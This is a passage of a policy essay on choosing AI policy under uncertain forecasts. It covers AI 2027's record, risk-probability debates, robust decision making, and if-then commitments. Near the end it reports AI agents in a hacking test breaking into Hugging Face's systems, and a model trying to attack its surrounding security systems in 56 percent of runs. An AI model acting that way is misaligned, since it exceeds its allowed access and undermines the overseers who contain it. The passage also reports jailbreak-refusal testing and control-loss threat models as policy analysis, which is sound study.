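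The new dates are uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report, which is the part a sceptic would most want to read. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 a little under 50 percent and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

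*AI 2027* made no policy recommendations, so there is no starting point for judging whether the team's advice changed with its forecasts. In December 2025, when its forecast dates were at about their latest, the AI Futures Project published early policy priorities for the United States. A month later, it wrote that superintelligence might still come soon and that people should prepare for that. It published Plan A, with its deal in 2029, in July 2026 and tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August. In November, it called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The team kept worrying about a fast takeoff after its forecast dates moved later. Earlier dates then made its advice more urgent and led it to put a pause by the companies before the international agreement.

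That is what we would expect from the invented example if the team's *p* stayed above the treaty's threshold throughout. Moving a median from 2028 to 2030 doesn't make a fast takeoff unlikely. But the same record would fit a team that wanted to slow AI down and would have recommended it whatever the forecast. The team could help readers distinguish the two explanations by naming the probability below which it would stop recommending a slowdown.

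In August the team clarified that its forecast dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. That is the right assumption for deciding whether to intervene, since a forecast that already included the intervention would make the intervention look unnecessary. But if governments do slow AI and nothing dramatic happens in 2027, nobody will learn much about whether the forecast was right.

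### Officials in a crisis

People advising a president may disagree about which policies should follow from a predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in the Day After AGI series at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Participants advised the president through a simulated crisis. First, intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying its own system had already reached AGI.

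The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

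The participants all had the same intelligence reports. In the terms of the example, they disagreed about the payoffs as well as about *p*, and people who disagree about payoffs can see the same short deadline as a reason to race or to negotiate. The exercise can't show that beliefs about timing caused the recommendations, because participants brought their own views and may have judged the time available to suit what they already wanted to do. Still, they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage, which suggests that at least some of them expected the answer to change their advice.

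### Can anyone put a number on the danger?

The argument so far depends on an assumed value of *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor object to assuming one when *p* is the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for this one.

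One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a reference class, meaning a group of comparable drivers. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

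Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Researchers have tried to predict how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, but even if that were right, it wouldn't help estimate the risk of losing control.

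That leaves personal judgement, on which informed people disagree. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records tried to persuade one another. After months of argument about the same evidence, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The forecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three quarters of them said 1 percent or less. If a restriction on AI were justified only when the risk exceeded 1 percent, most of the experts would support it and most of the forecasters would oppose it.

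A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, few events are rare enough for the two forecasts to differ, and the scores on those events differ only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that in that case it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

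They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting AI risk. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to inferring a probability of catastrophe from a forecast date, but they accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because people can check those and learn whom to trust. The dates in the AI Futures Project's forecasts are mostly of this kind, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a milestone like "human-level AI" is often too vague to be useful.

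### What follows if nobody can

In a comment on the essay at the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh L. Englander argued that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and have even less reason to claim, as they do, that it would probably increase the danger. Englander also argued that if governments should choose policies that help even when the risk is negligible, they should check that those policies also help when the risk is high.

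*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, similarly argues that everyone forecasts, and that "negligible" is just a vaguer forecast. Hickman adds that forecasts are useful for following how a risk changes. In the winter before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, newspapers disagreed about whether it would happen, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of this kind, on geopolitical questions that will be answered in a few weeks.

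Hickman's comparison with nuclear war is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, so the reference class is poor there too, and governments still have to think about how likely escalation is. Narayanan and Kapoor do distinguish the two cases in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Everyone knows nuclear war is possible, but they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show it. Their analogy is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. This is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't establish what a government should do in the meantime.

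Others have tried to supply the missing reference classes. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found that different choices gave starting estimates for the chance of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and concluded that there is a non-speculative case for concern. The result supports both sides, because the higher estimates are too large to ignore, but the highest is more than 1,600 times the lowest and the estimate still depends on which class someone chooses.

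The best reply, I think the example shows, doesn't need a precise number at all.

The treaty's expected value is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so anyone who prefers doing nothing is also relying on a forecast that *p* is lower. Anyone who prefers open release to transparency rules is relying on *p* being below 0.16. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend promoting open releases, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Their recommendation makes sense only if they consider superintelligence fairly unlikely for now.

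Their answer is about legitimacy. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, so they look mainly for errors that inflate the risk. Someone can accept that rule and still want to know which policy would do more good.

Economists have had much the same argument about climate change. Governments have used combined models of the climate and the economy to estimate the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013, Robert Pindyck argued that these models were close to useless for policy, because modellers chose important inputs arbitrarily and had no basis for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. He still favoured a carbon tax, because the possibility of a catastrophe was a reason to act even without a reliable estimate of it.

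The climate precedent applies only partly to AI. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out in the comments that climate economists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is unclear what risk "without any safety effort" would mean.

### How sure should a government be?

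Dean Ball, who worked on the federal government's AI Action Plan, acts on forecasts but doesn't try to calculate a probability of doom. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, Ball writes that a rough guess about the future may be enough for a personal decision. But a policy with real costs could affect millions of people, so Ball wants meaningfully higher confidence before recommending one.

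Ball applied the rule to California's SB 1047 in 2024. Ball suspected that AI models would soon create new biological and cybersecurity risks, but wasn't confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat to support a law. Ball said publicly that models still lacked the ability to reflect on a problem, notice their mistakes and backtrack, and promised to reconsider if that changed. Then OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. After trying it for a few weeks, Ball decided that it was the breakthrough that had been missing, and a year later supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

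Few people in this debate say in advance what would change their minds and then change them, as Ball did. But Ball's new view of the risk can't fully explain the different positions on the two bills, because the bills themselves differed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Ball's own rule requires less confidence to justify a lighter bill.

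Ball is cautious because laws are hard to undo. SB 1047 would have written thresholds for training compute into law, and Ball thinks they were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

Suppose the treaty in the invented example is irreversible, and a government that waits a year will find out whether the world is fast or slow. If the world is slow, the government chooses open release and gains 20. If the world is fast, it signs the treaty late and gains 50 instead of 90. Waiting is then worth 50*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* + 20, and signing now is better only when *p* is above about 0.56. This threshold is much higher than 0.33, which supports Ball. But if a late treaty is worth only 20, no more than transparency rules, the threshold falls to about 0.42.

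The rule works best when the warning comes early enough to act on. A commenter on Ball's essay argued that waiting also locks a country in if it means doing nothing during a critical period, and that good policies may become harder to pass as the politics of AI becomes more contentious. Ball came to support a bill about a year after o1. If AI is now doubling the pace of AI research, a year of waiting allows about as much progress as two years did before.

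### Krier's and Ngo's objections to scenarios

Séb Krier, who worked on AI for the British government in 2018, thinks the scenario format makes errors harder to see. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the team behind the plan, quotes his criticism at length and answers it point by point.

Krier's first complaint is that a scenario fixes its assumptions at the start, so readers end up arguing within those assumptions. Krier says it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. In Krier's view, scenarios also mix facts with the writers' predictions and wishes, and their detail makes them seem more coherent than they are. Krier credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with making this case well, and the team counts Ngo among its constructive critics.

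The Plan A team accepts part of this criticism. It wishes it had separated prediction from recommendation better, and wrote a separate list of assumptions partly for that reason. But it denies that a coherent scenario is easy to write. The team often wrote up an idea it liked, found that it contradicted something else in the plan, and had to choose between them. It also thinks other ways of recommending policy are worse, because they let people avoid making real claims about the future. This is a fair defence of writing a scenario, but a consistent scenario can still start from the wrong forecast.

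Krier also objects to having one big plan. Government strategies usually leave options open, and Krier thinks societies do better by trial and error, with precautions against a narrow set of risks such as engineered diseases. The team replies that Plan A allows more trial and error, because it gives people ten extra years to experiment before superintelligence. That answer is strong if AI develops quickly, but if it develops slowly, people would have had those years anyway, without the plan's expense and loss of freedom.

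The dispute about state power depends on the same question. Krier fears that equipment for monitoring data centres, and for shutting most training down, would give governments tools for repression, and notes that the inspections are designed to catch countries breaking the deal, not officials abusing it. The team answers that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that a president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments would see what the American government sees. But a power that a president has to invoke is easier to resist than equipment that is already running, and the equipment would still be there if the forecast was wrong. If Krier is right, the treaty does more harm in the slow world. Raising that harm from 30 to 60 in the example moves the treaty's threshold from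 0.33 to 0.48.

Krier compares the whole argument to a highly leveraged bet, because it piles one disputed assumption on another. If five independent assumptions each have an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33 percent. Plan A's assumptions aren't independent, though, since very fast AI research would also make fast economic change more likely. The plan also doesn't need all of them to be true. Krier doubts the scenario's forecast of 50 percent economic growth in 2032, and that forecast could be far too high without weakening the case for verifying what happens in data centres.

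The claim that AI systems will have dangerous goals of their own matters more. Krier calls this the "Sand God" view and says one can expect very capable AI without expecting a single entity with drives. The team responds that its scenario has many AI systems with different goals, and that engineers at the leading companies talk about AI motivations because it helps them predict what the systems do. That is a good reason to talk about motivations, but it doesn't show that future systems will want to take over. If they won't, much of the treaty's benefit in the fast world disappears.

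### AI 2027's record so far

Krier also complains that people in AI safety grade their political predictions selectively. *AI 2027* contains enough specific claims to check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is a self-assessment of the 2025 part, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) updated the results in August.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | What the team found |
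|---|---|
| A top score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| A leading American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |
| The best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index, probably more in reality |
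| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leading company is secure against criminal hackers and insiders | Probably not |

In February, the team estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Using the median of the individual predictions instead gives 84 percent, but nearly half of those predictions were about compute. An error in the original publication also affects the score. The team misdrew its curve for the length of coding task that AI can complete. Actual progress on this measure has been only about two-thirds as fast as that curve, but it has closely matched a typical run of the team's 2025 model.

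Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. On the measure most central to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, the team itself had graded reality at only 17 percent of the prediction. The objection was good at the time, but by August the team's overall estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, and revenue had overtaken the forecast. In November, the team concluded from METR's estimate that AI's acceleration of research, where *AI 2027* had looked weakest, was five months ahead of the scenario. That conclusion relies heavily on one investigation of one company.

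The team grades its own work, and an outsider might have chosen different measures. Even so, *AI 2027* has done much better on technology than its critics expected in 2025. Its worst misses concern China, which has not committed itself to the race as the scenario predicted, and public attention to AI, which the team calls its biggest predictive error, at least on the survey it chose as a measure. Plan A relies on forecasts of this kind, since its treaty requires alarming incidents to change minds in Washington and leaders in Beijing to decide they want a deal.

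## Can a policy be chosen without deciding which model is right?

A government that doesn't trust forecasts about Beijing or American public opinion still has to decide what to do about AI. It could look for a policy that would do reasonably well under most of the forecasts, without trying to determine which one is right.

Planners in water, energy and national defence have a method for choosing a policy without deciding which model is right, called *robust decision making*. It is meant for *deep uncertainty*, where decision makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely various futures are or what their actions would lead to. Lempert and Popper, analysts at RAND, developed it from work they began in the early 1990s on climate change and on eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied it to sustainable development in *Shaping the Next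 One Hundred Years*.

### Starting from the plan

Analysts usually make a prediction and then recommend whatever suits it. That works when the prediction is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise people argue about the forecast instead of the decision, or they agree on a plan that fails when the forecast turns out wrong. Robust decision making runs the analysis backward:

1. Take a plan that someone already favours.
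2. Use a computer model to see how the plan does under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. Work out what the failures have in common.
4. Change the plan to prevent those failures, test it again, and decide whether the improvement is worth the trouble.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND did this for a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and counted a failure whenever the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 cases. High costs came from three conditions occurring together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the amount soaking into the aquifers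 fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan generally did fine.

The agency then asked what it had to do immediately and what it could put off. RAND tested a version that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply with demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a preset threshold. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years, which cut them to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change came to support the plan, which makes sense because a sceptic would expect the agency never to need most of the corrective action.

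The method can also show that a confident conclusion depends on one questionable assumption. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured property owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money at almost any level of compensation above zero, so nobody had to predict how much a future Congress would pay.

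AI is a harder case. RAND could build a model of a region's water supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies and governments affect one another. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, proposes generating thousands of AI scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. The results would still depend on the rules programmers gave the software.

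Counting failures also reintroduces probabilities, because it treats every case as equally likely. If analysts ran 180 cases in which AI develops slowly and 20 in which it develops quickly, a policy that succeeded in every slow case and failed in every fast one would succeed in 90 percent of cases. Lempert and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting the conditions under which a plan fails as well as the number of failures, so a reader who thinks those conditions are likely can ignore the count.

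### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has tried a simpler version for AI that uses staff judgement instead of a computer model. CFG's *AI Preparedness* (2026) tests policy options for Europe against five scenarios. In Plateau, progress slows and openly available models spread. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete and neglect safety. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate common rules. In Takeoff, AI automates AI research.

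CFG began with more than forty options. Seven staff members independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation, and judged how well it would do in each scenario. They also recorded how confident they were in recommending each option and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those that staff recommended with high confidence and often placed in their top ten. If at least three people saw a serious downside to an option in particular scenarios, CFG flagged it as potentially controversial but could still keep it.

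| Aim | Options CFG kept |
|---|---|
| Build Europe's capacity | A unified capital market; AI experts in government at close to industry pay; zones with fast permits for data centres; agile research agencies; common rules for deploying AI; tax systems that can withstand automation |
| Defend its independence | AI-powered cyber defence; research to make models harder to misuse; high-security data centres; leverage in semiconductors; fewer dependencies in energy, materials and security; public skills and tools for democratic debate; industries that AI companies need |
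| Lead on global rules | AI safety research; clearer digital regulation; the EU's code of practice as a global baseline; technology for verifying agreements; a "CERN for AI"; partnerships with countries such as Canada and Japan; joint scientific programmes |

CFG doesn't name the options it dropped. It says that some important ones may be missing because they suit only a few scenarios, face prohibitive political barriers or fall outside its focus. The names would have helped readers distinguish options that aren't robust, such as one that does harm in Plateau, from options that no government would adopt. Political difficulty didn't always rule an option out, since CFG kept the unified capital market, the tax reforms and the reduction of dependencies even though all three received the lowest score for tractability.

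The test looks fairly easy to pass. CFG explains how valuable each of the twenty options would be in each scenario, and its explanations don't mention any scenario in which an option would do harm. About half the options matter least in Plateau, but most would cost as much there as in the other scenarios. For example, a high-security data centre is just as expensive if progress slows and few people want to steal what is inside it.

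CFG also judges the options mainly by what they do for Europe. It rates the data centre zones as critical in Takeoff because Europe would need its own computing power. Someone who wanted a worldwide halt might consider them harmful in that scenario, since inspectors would have more to watch. They and CFG could agree completely about what Takeoff would look like and still disagree about whether the policy is robust.

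Another problem is that CFG scored the options separately but warns governments not to pick and choose among them, because missing components would undermine the whole. It admits that its scoring doesn't capture how the options depend on one another. Europe seems more likely to adopt some of the twenty options than all of them, and if it adopted eight, for example, the scores wouldn't show how well those eight would work together.

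Even the list of futures involved choices. CFG built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least twenty countries have signed a binding safety agreement. Of the 512 possible combinations, staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. One they discarded was a world with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, which is the world in which encouraging open release would look best. CFG didn't think this world unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

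### What the rival forecasters agreed on

The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor found policies they could all support by talking, without scoring anything. In July 2025, several of them attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November.

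They endorsed more alignment research, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and examine its internal workings. But they thought nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence. They thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. In particular, current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

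They also wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models both during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. All of them thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible. They wanted governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an intelligence explosion, but they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and people can support watching for it without accepting the forecast.

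The list contains no limit on computing power, no licensing rule and no position on open models. The two teams also disagree about how much the agreed measures would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other forms of control to work even if alignment is imperfect. The AI 2027 team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it thinks a government could adopt the whole list and still lose control of AI.

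In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter hostile military AI, whatever course the technology takes. They argue against both trying to win the race to AGI and restricting its pace. But a government that declines to restrict the pace is relying on the pace not being the main danger, which the AI 2027 team disputes.

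### Measures that help in one world and harm in the other

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define a robust policy as one that remains helpful, or at least not harmful, if its key assumptions turn out to be wrong. They divide measures for resilience into four groups:

1. *Protecting society generally*, for instance by supporting the free press and fair labour markets.
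2. *Building the capacity to respond*, through research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
3. *Defending against AI risks directly*, with early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI.
4. *Spreading AI and control over it more widely*, by promoting competition and open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one.

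They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. The fourth would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously anyway and being ready to change course.

That readiness may not help much with open models, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. As CFG points out, anyone can then cheaply remove its safeguards. CFG proposes funding research on tamper-resistant safeguards, which would make open release less harmful in scenarios where it is dangerous. It concedes that such safeguards may not be technically possible, in which case Europe would have to choose between dangerous models and restrictive rules.

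Politicians usually respond to a disagreement like this by seeking a compromise, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is unlikely to work. Transparency needs no compromise because it helps under both views of AI. Nonproliferation is hard to compromise on because it would concentrate control over AI, which one side thinks is necessary and the other thinks is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor do think compromise is healthy in research funding, where a government can pay for both kinds of work.

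The invented example of fast and slow worlds shows how a compromise between two policies can be worse than a third policy. The compute treaty was worth +90 in the fast world and −30 in the slow one, while open release was worth −60 in the fast world and +20 in the slow one. A policy exactly halfway between them would be worth +15 in the fast world and −5 in the slow one. Transparency rules would be better in both worlds, at +20 and +5.

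Real compromises needn't average out like that. A government could restrict only the few most capable models and leave the rest open, which might prevent most of the danger and keep most of the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that training costs keep falling, so dangerous capabilities would spread to more people and the restrictions would have to become increasingly draconian. That is a good objection to a permanent rule, but a weaker one to a rule meant to gain a few years.

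### Choosing without a probability

Choosing by expected value required *p*, the probability of the fast world, but two other well-known rules don't need it. The first is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is best. The second is to choose the policy whose largest *regret* is smallest, where regret is the difference between what a policy achieves in a world and what the best available policy would have achieved there.

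The best policy is the treaty in the fast world, at +90, and open release in the slow world, at +20. Transparency rules therefore have a regret of 90 − 20 = 70 in the fast world and 20 − 5 = 15 in the slow one.

| Policy | Fast world | Slow world | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute treaty | +90 | −30 | −30 | 50 |
| Transparency rules | +20 | +5 | +5 | 70 |
| Open release of models | −60 | +20 | −60 | 150 |

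The worst-outcome rule selects transparency and the regret rule selects the treaty, even though both are applied to the same numbers. Both rules can be called robust, and neither uses a probability.

Transparency rules are also better than doing nothing in both worlds, so they are a "no regret" policy in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Their largest regret is still 70, because another policy may be much better. In practice, a government could combine transparency rules with either a treaty or open release, so it would have to choose only between those two.

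Each rule also has a weakness. The worst-outcome rule would still choose transparency if the treaty were worth 9,000 in the fast world, because it compares only the policies' worst results. The regret rule's choice can change when someone adds an option that the rule would never choose. Suppose a subsidy for adopting AI is worth +50 in the slow world and −60 in the fast one. The treaty's largest regret rises to 80, because in the slow world the government would have missed the subsidy. Transparency's stays at 70, so the rule now favors transparency over the treaty, although the value of each is unchanged in both worlds.

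### A treaty that takes effect only if needed

The water agency did best with a plan that changed when a measurement passed a threshold. A government could try the same with the treaty. It would negotiate the text and build the inspection equipment now, but bring the limits into force only if there is evidence that the world is fast. Suppose this *conditional policy* is worth +70 in the fast world, where the limits start a little late, and 0 in the slow world, where the preparations are unnecessary but do no net harm.

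Its regret is then 20 in both worlds, so its largest regret is far smaller than any other policy's. Its expected value, 70*p*, is also higher than any other policy's when *p* is between about 0.13 and 0.6. People who disagree a great deal about AI could therefore all prefer it without settling their disagreement.

But this result depends on the trigger firing on time. If it fires late, and the treaty achieves only +20 in the fast world, transparency rules are just as good there and better in the slow world, so a government would have no reason to choose the conditional policy over them. The conditional policy's largest regret would be 70, and a government following the regret rule would again choose the unconditional treaty.

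If the trigger has a chance *q* of firing on time, the conditional policy is worth 20 + 50*q* on average in the fast world. Under the regret rule, using that average, the conditional policy is better than the unconditional treaty as long as *q* is above 0.4. Someone who chooses by expected value and thinks the two worlds equally likely should require *q* to be above 0.8. A false alarm also matters, because it would trigger the treaty in the slow world, where it is worth −30. So a government that wants to avoid estimating how fast AI will develop must instead estimate how well its alarm will work. That may be easier, because the government can test parts of an alarm in advance.

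### What a usable trigger needs

In AI policy, conditional rules often take the form of *if-then commitments*, which require certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), presents them as a way to prepare for serious risks without slowing AI unnecessarily. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) specifies that the company also commits to delaying deployment if it needs more time for the safeguards.

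To be usable, a trigger needs a measurement, enough time to act on it, and someone who is bound to act.

Vague triggers for commitments are easy to pass without anyone responding. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that AI models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, so companies should pause now. A company could answer that people in 2020 didn't know which behaviour would turn out to matter, or that "looks like" deception covers too much. Both sides would have less to argue about if people had agreed on a measurable test beforehand.

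Precise triggers also need a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a treaty took effect when a company's AI progress reached 2.5 times its historical rate. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, extends both below and above that threshold. On that evidence, the treaty would not take effect if it required proof of the speed-up, but it would if the company had to rule the speed-up out.

The teams behind the joint statement are working on metrics to show early on whether the world is heading towards AI 2027 or towards normal technology. A conditional treaty would need very similar metrics to trigger it, and the trigger would be harder to dispute if both sides had accepted the metrics in advance.

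The water agency could review its plan every five years because it was planning over decades. In the race that *AI 2040* describes, even a monthly review would be far too slow. Governments might also need a year or two to get verification technology ready, so they have to start preparing without waiting for more evidence, even if the limits themselves depend on it.

*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty whose commitments take effect when developers find dangerous "red-line" capabilities in a model. One objection is that countries would race to the red line and hope they could stop there. A treaty could reduce this danger by setting the trigger well before the red line, but then the trigger would be met more often in worlds where AI was never going to cross that line.

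In 2026, OpenAI had to apply a trigger it had written in advance. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached that level. It slowed development and expanded testing while it was still unsure.

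OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the measurement was difficult even with a written definition. Astra scored 100 percent on an existing test of whether models can exploit known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data may have included material from the test, so it built another from 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts try Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and Astra broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

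OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that Astra came out two days later. This was 27 days after the warning. A limited set of organisations got it first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get it within days. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities to a smaller group of testers.

So a warning led to action before any known disaster involving Astra. The action demanded fairly little of OpenAI, though. It took several weeks, and the framework required better safeguards rather than an end to development. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. When it tested attempts to get around Astra's restrictions on hacking, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone else might have wanted a higher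 figure, or wanted to set the required figure before seeing the result.

OpenAI's other pause that summer came after AI agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. Afterwards it designed a test to see whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. A test like that might have given a useful warning beforehand, but OpenAI based it on the incident.

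Anthropic had made a more demanding promise, to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, it withdrew that promise in February 2026, explaining that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the promise, since it had competitors then too. A company is least likely to keep a commitment that binds only itself when keeping it would mean losing its lead. In June, Anthropic called for a global pause, which would avoid that problem by binding its rivals as well.

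Only governments could enforce such a pause, and they were not ready to. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (April 2026) recommends conditional controls that officials revise as evidence comes in, because public institutions cannot depend on a single forecast. In August, the Trump administration briefed companies on a process for evaluating models before release. Axios reported that companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about Astra's delay.

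## What justifies a policy whose supporters disagree about why it is needed?

A company that pauses its own training has to explain itself mainly to investors and staff. A government that made every company pause would have to justify itself to people who think superintelligence is a year away, people who think it is decades away and people who think the idea makes no sense. It could try to persuade them all to accept one forecast, or it could look for a measure that each of them supports for their own reasons. If it chose the second approach, someone might fairly ask why conflicting reasons justify the measure.

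### How courts decide without settling the theory

Judges often face this difficulty. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), they handle it by agreeing on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, and by offering no more theory than the case requires.

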